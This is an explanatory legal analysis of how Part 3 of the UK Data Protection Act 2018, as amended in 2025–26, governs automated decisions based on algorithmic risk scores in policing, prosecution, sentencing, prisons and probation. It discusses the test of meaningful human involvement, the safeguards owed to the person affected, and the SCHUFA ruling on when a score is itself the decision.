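# Meaningful human review of algorithmic scores in UK law enforcement: Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018

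## Which decisions are at issue, and how do algorithmic scores enter them?

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how police forces, prosecutors, prisons, probation services and criminal courts in the United Kingdom may handle personal information when they deal with crime. Some of that information now goes into statistical models, which use a person's age, criminal record and circumstances to estimate what the person will do next. An officer or official sees the estimate and then makes a decision about that person. The Act has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone, and since February 2026 their application has depended on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Which decisions the rules cover depends on who makes each decision in a criminal case and where the scores are used.

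### What Part 3 covers

Most uses of personal data in the UK fall under the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept when it left the EU. Part 3 is a separate regime for criminal law enforcement, based on a different EU measure, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Framework for Adequacy Discussions*, Part 3 also covers law enforcement work outside the reach of EU law, so that agencies can apply one set of standards to most of what they do.

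Part 3 applies only to "competent authorities". Schedule 7 to the Act lists many of them by name or type, including chief constables, ministerial government departments (such as the Ministry of Justice, which runs prisons and probation), the Director of Public Prosecutions, the Parole Board and "a court or tribunal". A body not on the list also qualifies to the extent that statute gives it law enforcement functions, such as a council when it prosecutes a dishonest trader. Section 30 excludes the intelligence services, which have their own rules in Part 4.

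A police force can move between regimes in the same day, because the regime depends on the main purpose for which the force uses the data. In *Scope and key definitions*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says that footage from an officer's body-worn camera at the scene of an assault falls under Part 3, while a survey asking the public what they think of the force falls under the UK GDPR. The government's paper gives a harder example, in which a Border Force officer finds that a visitor has lied about his plans, which is a crime, but removes him from the country without seeking a prosecution. The government considers that the general regime applies, because the crime was incidental to the officer's work. Decisions about a suspect in custody clearly fall under Part 3. The ICO notes that the choice of regime affects people's rights, the legal basis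 of the processing and record-keeping.

The data subject is the living person whom the data are about, here usually a suspect, defendant or prisoner. The controller is the competent authority that determines why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for compliance. In a police station the controller is the chief constable, so a custody sergeant who acts on a score is not the person responsible for it under data protection law. Profiling, under section 33, means automated processing that evaluates something personal about an individual, in particular by analysing or predicting matters such as reliability, behaviour or movements. An estimate of whether someone will reoffend is profiling, whether it comes from a short formula in a spreadsheet or a neural network.

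### From arrest to release

In an invented case, police in England arrest Lewis, a 23-year-old with four previous convictions, on suspicion of burglary. At the police station, the custody officer, usually a sergeant, makes the first decisions. Section 37 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) requires the officer to decide whether there is enough evidence to charge Lewis. If there is not, the officer must release him, with or without bail, unless there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to secure or preserve evidence, or to obtain it by questioning him. The officer must write down the grounds for any detention, normally in front of Lewis.

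Even without software, investigating officers can have the real influence over a detention decision for which the custody officer is formally responsible. The charity Transform Justice (2023) found that investigating officers often want a suspect detained because it helps their investigation, and that they bring custody officers a virtual "fait accompli".

Once there is enough evidence, someone has to decide whether to charge Lewis or deal with him in another way. The custody officer decides whether he waits on bail or in a cell. Police make some charging decisions, but a prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) more commonly makes them. The alternative to charging is an out-of-court disposal, such as a caution, or an agreement under which the suspect completes a programme and avoids prosecution. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary used between 2016 and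 2021, helped custody officers decide whom to offer such a programme. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) found that CPS prosecutors, by contrast, made charging decisions without algorithmic aids.

If the prosecutor authorises a charge, the custody officer has a second decision to make. Section 38 of PACE requires the officer to release Lewis unless one of a list of grounds applies. A few concern present facts, such as doubt about his name or address, but the important ones are forecasts. The officer may detain him if there are reasonable grounds for believing that he will fail to appear in court, or that detention is necessary to prevent him from committing an offence or interfering with the investigation.

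The court makes the next forecast when it decides whether to grant bail. Every criminal case starts in the magistrates' court, and about 95% of offences stay there. Under the Bail Act 1976, the court may refuse bail if it is satisfied there are "substantial grounds for believing" that Lewis would fail to surrender, commit an offence on bail or obstruct justice. PACE requires the custody officer to consider largely the same things, so the officer and the court answer much the same questions within a short time of each other. The Sentencing Act 2026 limits the court's power to refuse bail. The Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when* explains that fewer exceptions to bail will apply where the court thinks an immediate prison sentence unlikely.

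Risk scores only loosely match the statutory question in these bail decisions, which is what a particular defendant would do in the weeks or months before his trial. HART estimated whether a person would commit an offence within two years. In a 2022 survey, Zilka and colleagues went through the system stage by stage and named no algorithmic tool for the court's bail decision. However, they said their list was incomplete, and a tool may have been tested since.

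Scores do reach the courtroom at sentencing. If Lewis pleads guilty or is convicted, the magistrates or a judge will sentence him within national guidelines, and they can first ask the probation service for a pre-sentence report. A probation officer interviews him and writes the report, often on the same day in the magistrates' court. In the Crown Court, the report may require a three-week adjournment and a full assessment under OASys, the Offender Assessment System. Either way, the report includes predictive scores, so the court sees them as part of the probation officer's advice.

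Suppose the judge sentences Lewis to three years. Prison staff must then give him a security category, and a digital service suggests one, which they can accept or change. His release needs no forecast. The Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* explains that, under rules due to take effect on 1 October 2026, most people with a standard fixed-term sentence will be released automatically after a third or a half of it, unless they have been given extra days for serious misconduct. Lewis would generally be released after a year. The Parole Board controls the release of people with life sentences, and of others whom the court has assessed as dangerous or of particular concern.

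The forecast can matter again after release. Probation officers actively supervise people like Lewis during the second third of the sentence but generally not during the last third, though a breach of conditions can still send them back to prison. Julius (2026), in *Sentencing Act 2026*, an account for the charity network Clinks, lists exceptions, including the people whom probation assesses as most likely to reoffend, who stay under active supervision until the sentence ends. The new framework also ties the intensity of supervision to risk and the likelihood of reoffending, supported by assessment tools. An estimate of how likely Lewis is to reoffend could therefore help determine whether he reports to a probation officer for one year or two.

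Zilka and colleagues recorded most of the following tools in 2022, when some of the police systems may already have been out of active use. HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) describes the last one, the *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, in its own public record.

| Tool | User | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| HART | Durham Constabulary, 2016–2021 | A high, moderate or low risk of offending within two years |
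| Gangs Violence Matrix | Metropolitan Police | A red, amber or green harm score for suspected gang members |
| Corvus IOM Case | West Yorkshire Police | A low, medium or high risk of reoffending |
| Offender risk score | Avon and Somerset Police | A number from 0 to 100 that combines likelihood of offending with potential harm |
| OGRS (Offender Group Reconviction Scale) | Prisons and probation | The likelihood of proven reoffending within one and two years |
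| RSR (Risk of Serious Recidivism) | Probation | The likelihood of a seriously harmful offence within two years |
| RoSH (Risk of Serious Harm) | Prisons and probation | A level from low to very high |
| OASys | Prisons and probation | A full assessment of risks and needs, which includes several scores |
| Digital categorisation service | Prisons | A suggested security category |
| Violence in Prisons Estimator | Prisons | The number of violent incidents a prisoner may be involved in over the next year |

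More algorithmic tools are being studied and proposed. In December 2025 the government published *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a study of whether new algorithms could better predict serious violence. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), writing for the probation inspectorate, describe increasing experimentation, with proposals to use AI to assess risk, plan sentences and monitor compliance.

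### How a risk score is made

Developers base a risk score on other people's past cases. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, divide the development process into four steps: developers choose a set of past cases, fit a model to them, test it, and build it into software that shows the result to front-line staff.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. A police force takes the records of 10,000 people it arrested some years ago and checks which of them were convicted of a new offence within two years. It picks two facts it knew at the time of arrest, age and number of previous convictions. Facts used this way are called predictors.

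| Group | People | Convicted again within two years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, three or more convictions | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 25 or over, three or more convictions | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Under 25, fewer than three convictions | 3,000 | 900 | 30% |
| 25 or over, fewer than three convictions | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |

Lewis, at 23 with four convictions, belongs in the first row, and his score is 60%. The force should test the model on cases that were not used to build it, to see whether about 60% of people like him come back. Even if so, about 40 in every 100 do not, and the score does not show which group Lewis is in.

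Real tools use more predictors, too many for a table with a row for each combination, so a statistical method is used to calculate how much each one should count. HART had 34 predictors. OGRS uses only a few. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch, staff using the third version enter the person's gender, type of offence, number of previous sanctions, and age at the first sanction and at the current conviction. The calculator returns two percentages.

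Custody staff may never see a percentage, because many tools sort people into bands, and someone has to set the cut-offs between them. If the force in the example labels everyone at 50% or above "high risk", it labels 1,000 people, including 400 who would not be reconvicted, and misses 2,100 of the 2,700 who would be. Lowering the cut-off to 40% reduces the number missed to 1,300, but the label then covers 3,000 people, including 1,600 who would not be reconvicted. If the force raises the cut-off to 65%, Lewis is no longer high risk, though nothing about him has changed. Each cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another, so no calculation can show which is right. The choice is a policy judgement, which the force makes long before Lewis arrives at the station.

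The choice of outcome matters as much. The toy model counts convictions and OGRS counts proven reoffending, so both leave out undetected crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will tend to collect longer records for the same conduct. Zilka and colleagues raise the concern that such distortions from policing can feed into the scores that a court later reads in pre-sentence reports.

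### Who has decided?

Public bodies usually describe these scores as advice. HMPPS writes in a policy note on its predictor of sexual reoffending that the score is only one part of an assessment that also involves professional judgement, and does not automatically determine the level of risk at which staff manage someone. Prison staff can change the category that the digital service suggests. Formally, then, a named person takes every decision on Lewis's route through the system.

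Zilka and colleagues doubt that this settles much. They argue that leaving accountability with practitioners is valuable only where they can effectively verify or challenge the output, and often they cannot. Suppose Lewis's custody officer sees "high risk" on a screen, has no way to find out what lies behind it, and refuses him a place on a programme that would have kept him out of court. The officer signs the record and has the power to decide otherwise, but the refusal depends mostly on the past cases, the two predictors and the 50% threshold, all of which other people chose in advance. This raises the question of who has made the decision when a person acts on a score in this way.

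## What does the Act require, and what changed in February 2026?

Under the Data Protection Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, even if a custody officer signed the record. Until 5 February 2026, a police force could take a solely automated decision with serious consequences for someone only if the law required or authorised it. That limit now covers only decisions that use certain sensitive data, which includes data about race or health but not criminal records. Data protection law now allows a force to let a computer decide about a suspect based on a reoffending score, provided the force puts some safeguards in place.

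### The rule until February 2026

The old rule came from Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which required member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that had an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affected them. A state could authorise exceptions by law, but the law had to contain safeguards, including a right to human intervention by the controller. Article 11 also allowed automated decisions based on race, health and similar data only with suitable safeguards, and banned profiling that discriminated against people on those grounds.

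The main prohibition, in section 49 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, barred a controller from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised that decision. The ban covered every kind of personal data, so it applied equally to decisions based on previous convictions and those based on medical records. Neither section 49 nor section 50 repeated the directive's ban on discriminatory profiling.

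Section 50 covered the automated decisions that the law allowed. The controller had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had made a decision solely by automated means. The person then had a month from receiving the notice to ask the controller either to reconsider the decision or to make a new one that was not solely automated. The controller had to comply within a month and write back with the outcome.

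Section 49 did not define two of its key phrases. The ICO's guidance on the old rule, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, explained the first, "based solely on automated processing", as meaning without human intervention. On a literal reading, any human step took a decision outside the ban, even a sergeant clicking "accept" on every recommendation. The second phrase was "required or authorised by law". Police do much of their work under general common law powers, and if those were enough to authorise an automated decision, section 49 prohibited very little. The directive favours a narrower reading, because under it the authorising law was meant to contain safeguards, though a force could have replied that section 50 supplied them. The same argument can be made under the new law, which uses the same phrase.

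### The government's case for change

The Conservatives' replacement, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, lapsed at the 2024 general election. Labour then brought back much of its scheme for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who introduced that Bill in the House of Lords in November 2024, gave the government's reasons in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024). She said that organisations did not know when they could take solely automated decisions or which safeguards applied, and that some responded with "hollow attempts at token human involvement". She said the Bill would set out the safeguards clearly and that only meaningful human involvement would count.

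Jones was talking about Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the equivalent rule for businesses and most public services. The government gave less explanation for changing the police rule. Its online summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says that some changes to Part 3 mirror the general ones for consistency, while others help law enforcement agencies work more efficiently. The complaint about token involvement applies reasonably well to a custody suite, but it is a reason to make the test of human involvement stricter, not to narrow the ban itself.

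Several peers objected to narrowing the prohibition. Lord Vaux, a crossbencher (a member of no party), said the Bill would replace a broad prohibition with wider permission "with fewer safeguards", according to Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*. *Data Use and Access Bill*, a joint letter to the Commons committee examining the Bill, called the old protection a "keystone AI safeguard" and warned that weakening it would damage public confidence in the technology.

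### The new test of human involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced sections 49 and 50 with sections 50A to 50D. Under section 50A, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but the ICO has drafted criteria.

On its face, the new wording covers more decisions than the old. The sergeant who clicks "accept" without reading anything is a human in the process, but his involvement is hard to call meaningful, so his decisions would probably count as solely automated. Another part of section 80 supports this reading. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. Under that test, the sergeant's decisions would not be entirely automated, because he could have clicked "reject".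 Parliament chose different words for the police in the same section, which suggests that the police need more than a power to overrule the computer.

Section 50A also requires anyone who applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This applies both to a chief constable planning a new system and to a judge hearing a challenge to it. A reoffending score is profiling, so the issue arises every time an officer uses one. If the officer in Lewis's case refuses him a place on a programme because the screen shows "high risk", profiling accounts for almost the whole decision. It accounts for less if the officer also weighs the victim's wishes and what Lewis said in interview. The Act sets no maximum for profiling, and a decision that relies heavily on a score does not automatically fail the test.

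In December 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that the law require a reviewer to have competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an analytical understanding of the data. The debate is in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024* (2024). He pointed out that Jones had tabled the same amendment in opposition. She replied that the Bill already went beyond "a tick-box exercise", and quoted ICO guidance that involvement must be active and not a token gesture. Clement-Jones asked whether ministers would define the term in regulations or whether the Bill already defined it. Jones said the definition was already in the Bill.

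The Bill included the requirement but did not explain how to meet it. In a later speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Clement-Jones proposed giving the government six months to produce a definition with the ICO or explain why none was needed. Section 80 as passed contains no such duty. The Lords did vote on one amendment to the clause, from the Conservative Viscount Camrose, which would have required AI used in automated decisions to have due regard to principles such as fairness and transparency. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records that it lost by 112 votes to 79. Both that amendment and the one on reviewers' competence would have changed the UK GDPR half of the clause, not the police half.

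Jones's answers could still matter in court. Under the House of Lords ruling in *Pepper v Hart*, judges may look at a minister's clear statements to Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, and "meaningful" is highly ambiguous. A force that defended a tick-box review would have to deal with the minister's assurance that the law required more.

A smaller change narrowed the definition of a significant decision. The old law covered any decision that significantly affected someone, but the new law covers only those with a significant adverse effect. In its explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), the government says it made this change because people are unlikely to see most decisions by law enforcement bodies as positive. If a system automatically accepted some suspects onto a programme and rejected others, only the rejections could be significant decisions.

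### Why a criminal record is not sensitive

Section 50B contains the remaining ban. A controller may not take a significant decision by solely automated means if the decision relies, even partly, on sensitive processing, unless the person has given explicit consent or the law requires or authorises the decision.

Sensitive processing, as defined in section 35(8) of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, covers data that reveal a person's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic and biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include offending history. The UK GDPR restricts the use of criminal records in a separate article, but under Part 3, where nearly all the data concern crime, they are ordinary data.

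The model from the previous section gives Lewis a score of 60%, which puts him over the threshold. Neither of its predictors, age and previous convictions, is sensitive. Suppose the force connects the model directly to its case system, so that the system refuses a place on the programme to anyone over the threshold without an officer looking at the file. Suppose also that losing the place is serious enough to make this a significant decision. In January 2026 the refusal would have been unlawful unless some law required or authorised it. Since February the force has not needed such a law and can run the system as long as it has safeguards in place.

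The same applies when an officer looks at the file but adds nothing to the score. Before February, finding that the officer's involvement was not meaningful could have made the decision unlawful. For a score like Lewis's, that finding now means only that the force owed him safeguards. The Act now forbids fewer solely automated decisions, although more decisions may count as solely automated.

Other law still limits what a police force can automate. PACE gives detention decisions to custody officers, and a force could not hand them to software just because section 49 no longer applies. Part 3 also requires all processing to be lawful and fair. Unless the person consents, the processing must be necessary for a task the authority carries out for law enforcement purposes.

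An automated decision based even partly on health data, however, would fall within the ban. A full OASys assessment covers matters such as drug misuse and emotional wellbeing, some of which would probably count as health data. The controller could rarely rely on consent. The explanatory notes say that consent is not freely given if a person cannot withdraw it without suffering for it, and a suspect who wants to leave a cell would find it hard to refuse. Section 50B also requires the person to have explicitly consented to the controller's use of all the data behind the decision, so a score that combined health answers with police records would need consent for both.

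If people of one ethnic group mostly live in certain streets, a model that uses postcodes can treat them differently without any data on ethnicity. Clement-Jones told the Lords that postcode, nationality and sex would all have weaker protection under the new rules. It is uncertain whether a postcode "reveals" racial origin under section 35(8). In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sexual orientation only indirectly, for example by naming a spouse. UK courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it. A postcode is also a weaker clue than a spouse's name, since it gives at most a probability that someone belongs to an ethnic group. A force whose model relied on postcodes would have an arguable case that section 50B did not apply, though it would still have to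 comply with the Equality Act 2010.

Ministers could close the gap without a new Act. Section 42A, also added in 2025, lets them add new kinds of sensitive processing by regulation, though not remove the original ones. If they added offending history, the old ban would again apply to reoffending scores.

### What the person can ask for

Section 50C requires the controller to have safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated. These safeguards must give the person affected information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision.

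This list omits several details that were in section 50, although it looks longer. The controller no longer has to send written notice of each decision. According to the explanatory notes, the police safeguards mirror those in the UK GDPR, which let organisations use personalised or general notices as long as the information is clear and helps people exercise their rights. A poster in the custody suite might therefore be enough, though a suspect who reads it may not know that a computer decided his case. The controller no longer has a one-month deadline to respond, and the person has lost the express right to a new decision that is not solely automated. However, the person is no longer limited to one month to make a request. The controller must also use plain language, provide the information free of charge and help people exercise these rights.

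Section 50C also sets no express standard for the human intervention it requires. It refers to "human intervention", where section 50A refers to "meaningful human involvement". In committee, Camrose proposed requiring the person who intervenes to have enough competence and authority to be effective. Otherwise, he said, people might ask for a human and get someone who could neither understand the problem nor fix it, which would leave the process "not very far from pointless". Section 80 as passed does not include his wording. A court could still infer that the intervention must be able to change something, because the stated purpose of the measures is to safeguard people's rights.

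### Reconsideration after the event

Section 50C(3) allows a controller to leave out all four safeguards, but only if the exemption is required for a listed reason. These reasons include avoiding obstruction of an investigation, avoiding prejudice to the prevention or detection of crime, and protecting public or national security. The controller must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Section 50 had no such exemption.

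It makes sense in some cases. If software picks people for covert surveillance, telling them would defeat the purpose, and having an officer check each choice soon afterwards is better than having nobody check. It would be much harder to justify for Lewis. He already knows he is under arrest, and telling him that he lost his place on a programme because of a score would not normally harm the burglary investigation.

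Clement-Jones called it "an affront to justice" that police could secretly take automated decisions that damage someone's life. He added that the Bill did not provide for what should happen if the human reviewer found the computer was wrong. The ICO's guide for law enforcement agencies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, updated June 2026), calls the reconsideration required by the same provision a new safeguard. That is fair, because a human must now reconsider these decisions without being asked, whereas under section 50 the person affected had to request it. But the person affected also loses a good deal. Someone who never learns of a decision cannot correct a mistake in the data behind it, and the officer who reconsiders it may be looking at the same mistaken record.

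Clement-Jones was also largely right about the missing remedy. The Act refers to "the conclusion reached on reconsideration", which implies that the reviewer makes a fresh decision, but it does not expressly require the controller to undo the effects of the first decision or tell the person about it. Delay makes this worse in a police station. If the system refuses Lewis a place on Friday night and an officer reconsiders on Monday, Lewis may already have been charged and brought before the magistrates.

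The exemption lifts the safeguards in section 50C but not the ban in section 50B, so a force cannot use it to justify an automated decision based on health or race.

### The minister's power to say what counts

Section 50D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations specifying cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. The regulations could tighten the test, for instance by providing that an officer who has not seen the reasons for a score is not meaningfully involved. They could also loosen it by providing that an officer's confirmation on a screen is enough. A decision confirmed that way would no longer count as solely automated, so neither the safeguards nor the ban on using sensitive data would apply to it.

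Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, feared the looser version. He told the Lords about a Dutch case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed after software flagged them for fraud. Uber's staff had played some part, but the court found it little more than "a purely symbolic act" and applied the European ban on solely automated decisions. Colville argued that a UK minister could declare that kind of involvement sufficient. Camrose, who had worked on the earlier Bill as a Conservative minister, now wanted to delete that power. He preferred to have official guidance, let controllers decide individual cases and leave disputes to the courts.

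The government answered that technology changes quickly and that the power would let ministers clarify the law in response. Jones said the government had considered each of the Bill's delegated powers and found it proportionate. Both Houses must approve the regulations, and the minister must generally consult the Information Commissioner first. These checks are fairly weak, since Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole, and it rarely rejects them. The police version of the power is slightly wider than the general one because it expressly allows ministers to amend section 50A.

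The power over safeguards is narrower. Ministers can add to the four measures in section 50C, set requirements for them or rule out measures that fall short, but they cannot remove any of the four. The Conservatives' earlier Bill seems to have given ministers more freedom. Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) records that in March 2024 Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to stop ministers removing or varying safeguards under section 50D of that Bill.

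The government does not appear to have used section 50D yet. The official text of Part 3, up to date to 20 May 2026, shows no amendment made under it, and the ICO's June 2026 guide mentions no regulations about meaningful involvement. Ministers may still have used the power, because they could describe the relevant cases in a separate instrument without changing the wording of the Act. If they have not, controllers, the ICO and the courts decide what counts as meaningful involvement.

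### Decisions taken before 5 February 2026

The old rules still apply to some decisions taken before 5 February 2026. Regulation 5 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* regulations, made in January 2026, preserves them for decisions to which section 50(2) applied. In the police regime, these are solely automated significant decisions that were required or authorised by law. People affected by them still have the right to written notice and, within a month of receiving it, to ask for reconsideration. If a force never sent the notice, the month has not started.

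Regulation 5 does not mention the decisions that were most open to challenge, which are solely automated decisions that no law authorised. These breached section 49, but section 50(2) never applied to them. The explanatory note to the regulations says more broadly that the new rules cover only decisions taken on or after the start date, but the note is not part of the law. The Interpretation Act 1978 probably fills the gap, because it normally preserves liabilities that arose under a law before its repeal. If a force made an unauthorised, solely automated decision about someone in 2025, that person should therefore still be able to rely on section 49.

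| | Until 5 February 2026 (sections 49 and 50) | Since 5 February 2026 (sections 50A to 50D) |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely automated" | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement, taking account of the extent of profiling |
| Decisions covered | Adverse legal effect, or any significant effect | Adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect |
| Solely automated decision on a score built from age and convictions | Banned unless required or authorised by law | Allowed with safeguards |
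| The same decision using health or race data | Banned unless required or authorised by law | Banned unless required or authorised by law, or based entirely on data used with explicit consent |
| Telling the person | Written notice of each decision | Information about such decisions, in no set form |
| Human reconsideration | On request within a month of the notice, with a month for the controller to comply | Human intervention on request, with no set deadline |
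| Exemption from safeguards | None | For listed reasons, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision afterwards |
| Ministers' powers | To add safeguards | To add safeguards, and to declare what is or is not meaningful involvement |

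## When is the score itself the decision?

Section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018* applies the test of meaningful human involvement to "the taking of the decision", but the Act does not define a decision. When a custody officer refuses Lewis a place on a programme because of his score, the decision could be either the officer's refusal or the calculation that put him at 60%. No human took part in the calculation, so if that is the decision, it is solely automated however carefully the officer thinks about the case afterwards.

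### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely someone is to repay a loan. Like the police tools' scores, these are based on the assumption that a person will behave as similar people have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

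The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act. OQ appealed to a German court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, that it could if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The court considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. The GDPR does not define a decision, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the court held that the word was broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's profiling was automated. The third condition concerned the effect on OQ, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Because the score played "a determining role", the court held that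 producing it was itself a decision.

The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, and the lender generally did not have the information to give one. Two companies could therefore avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The ruling has limits. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. It did not say how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as the decision, or examine how bank staff used scores. Its concern about the gap also depended on there being three parties. A police force that builds and uses its own tool is the controller at both steps, so it cannot send Lewis elsewhere for an explanation. The gap can reappear when one authority produces the score and another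 acts on it, for example when probation supplies a score to a court.

### What weight a UK court can give it

The CJEU decided SCHUFA after 31 December 2020, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may "have regard" to it under section 6 of the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*.

In practice, UK courts have been reluctant to depart from EU case law on data protection. The Court of Appeal's *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025) concerned 432 members of the Sussex Police pension scheme, whose benefit statements had gone to old addresses. Equiniti wanted the court to dismiss claims below a threshold of seriousness. The court refused because EU data protection law has no such threshold and it saw no good reason to create one. Curtain and Foster (2025), in *Court of Appeal confirms no de minimis principle applies in data protection*, quote its view that departing from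 the CJEU's approach to the GDPR would need "sufficiently compelling legal reasons". The court added that a departure would generally be "a political choice and a legislative option".

That gives limited help to anyone who wants a UK court to adopt SCHUFA. *Farley* was about the GDPR, while Part 3 comes from the Law Enforcement Directive, and Parliament rewrote Part 3's rule on automated decisions in 2025. A police force could argue that Parliament has now made the political choice.

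Lawyers disagreed about the ruling's effect even before the UK replaced its Article 22. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, thought the ruling had "very significant persuasive value" because the UK's Article 22 was still materially the same as the EU's. That reason is now weaker. The law firm Bristows, in *who is making the automated decisions*, expected the Conservatives' earlier Bill to reduce the ruling's impact by limiting the ban to sensitive data. But the scope of the ban is separate from what counts as a decision, which Parliament did not change.

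Part 3's narrower ban may make SCHUFA easier for a UK court to accept. In the EU, treating a score as a decision makes it unlawful unless an exception applies. Lewis's score uses no sensitive data, so treating it as a decision under Part 3 would only require the force to give him safeguards.

### The score as evidence

On the narrower reading, a score is only evidence until a person acts on it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the UK GDPR by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes processing personal data, profiling and decision-making as three stages, and says that, strictly, profiling comes before the decision.

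The duty in section 50A to consider how far a decision "is reached by means of profiling" supports this, because it suggests that profiling is a route to the decision. If the score were the decision, the answer would always be "entirely", and the duty would serve little purpose.

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, written shortly before the SCHUFA judgment, defended the broader reading. They considered the objection that this reading makes the word "solely" redundant by catching decisions in which a human was involved, and replied that one process can contain several decisions. The human's final decision stays outside the rule, and the automated one before it is judged separately. The same reasoning works for Part 3, since nothing in section 50A limits a case to one decision. They also argued that courts could then stop asking whether human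 involvement was meaningful and look only at the effect of the automated step. A UK court cannot do that, because Parliament has put that question in the Act.

The CJEU has treated some automated results in law enforcement as leads. Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, describes its 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, which governments screen by computer for possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, five out of six people the screening flagged were false matches. The court required officials to check each match individually before passing it on, and to prefer their own result to the computer's.

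A lead that no one checks becomes, in effect, the decision. Biltgen also recounts an older case in which Spain refused visas or entry to two Algerians, both married to Spaniards, solely because German authorities had put alerts about them on a shared database. The court held the refusals unlawful. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, wrote that adopting an alert automatically amounted to delegating the decision to the authority that issued it. The case concerned free movement, not data protection, but a custody officer who adopts every score is delegating the decision in much the same way.

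The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 is closer to the broad reading. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. "May influence" is a much easier test to meet than "draws strongly", and almost any score that an officer reads would meet it. The draft covers the UK GDPR rather than Part 3, but the two regimes now use the same test of human involvement.

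The ICO excludes systems that merely apply a rule a human has set, such as a shop's computer that rejects a type of payment card. If Lewis's force barred everyone with more than three convictions from the programme, the force would have made that decision when it adopted the rule. A model that estimates his behaviour from his age and record evaluates him, so its output could be a decision. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager reviews clocking-in data and warns an employee about lateness, and the ICO treats the warning as the decision. We can infer little about risk scores from this example, because the clocking-in system only counted late arrivals and predicted nothing.

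### Three uses of a score

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined what they call multi-stage profiling, in which automated and human steps follow one another. They identified five complications, including the difficulty of locating the decision. Applying the two readings to particular uses of a score makes the other four clearer.

**A score that decides eligibility.** Suppose Lewis's force offers its programme only to people below a certain score, much as Durham reserved its programme for people whom HART rated moderate risk. If the officer has no power to make exceptions, the refusal is solely automated under either reading, whether it happens on the screen or in the officer's record, because the officer contributes nothing to it.

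The two readings can give different answers if the officer can make exceptions. Suppose officers in this force refuse 97 of every 100 suspects above the cut-off. Under SCHUFA, a court could find that the score determines the outcome and is therefore the decision, even if Lewis's officer spent half an hour on his file. On the narrower reading, that half hour could make the refusal a human decision. Suppose instead that officers in another force often overrule the score, but Lewis's officer simply copies the result on the screen. On the narrower reading, the score would be the decision in his case. Under SCHUFA it might not be, because the score is not decisive across the force. SCHUFA is therefore not always the stricter approach, since it focuses on the pattern across many cases rather than on what happened in one.

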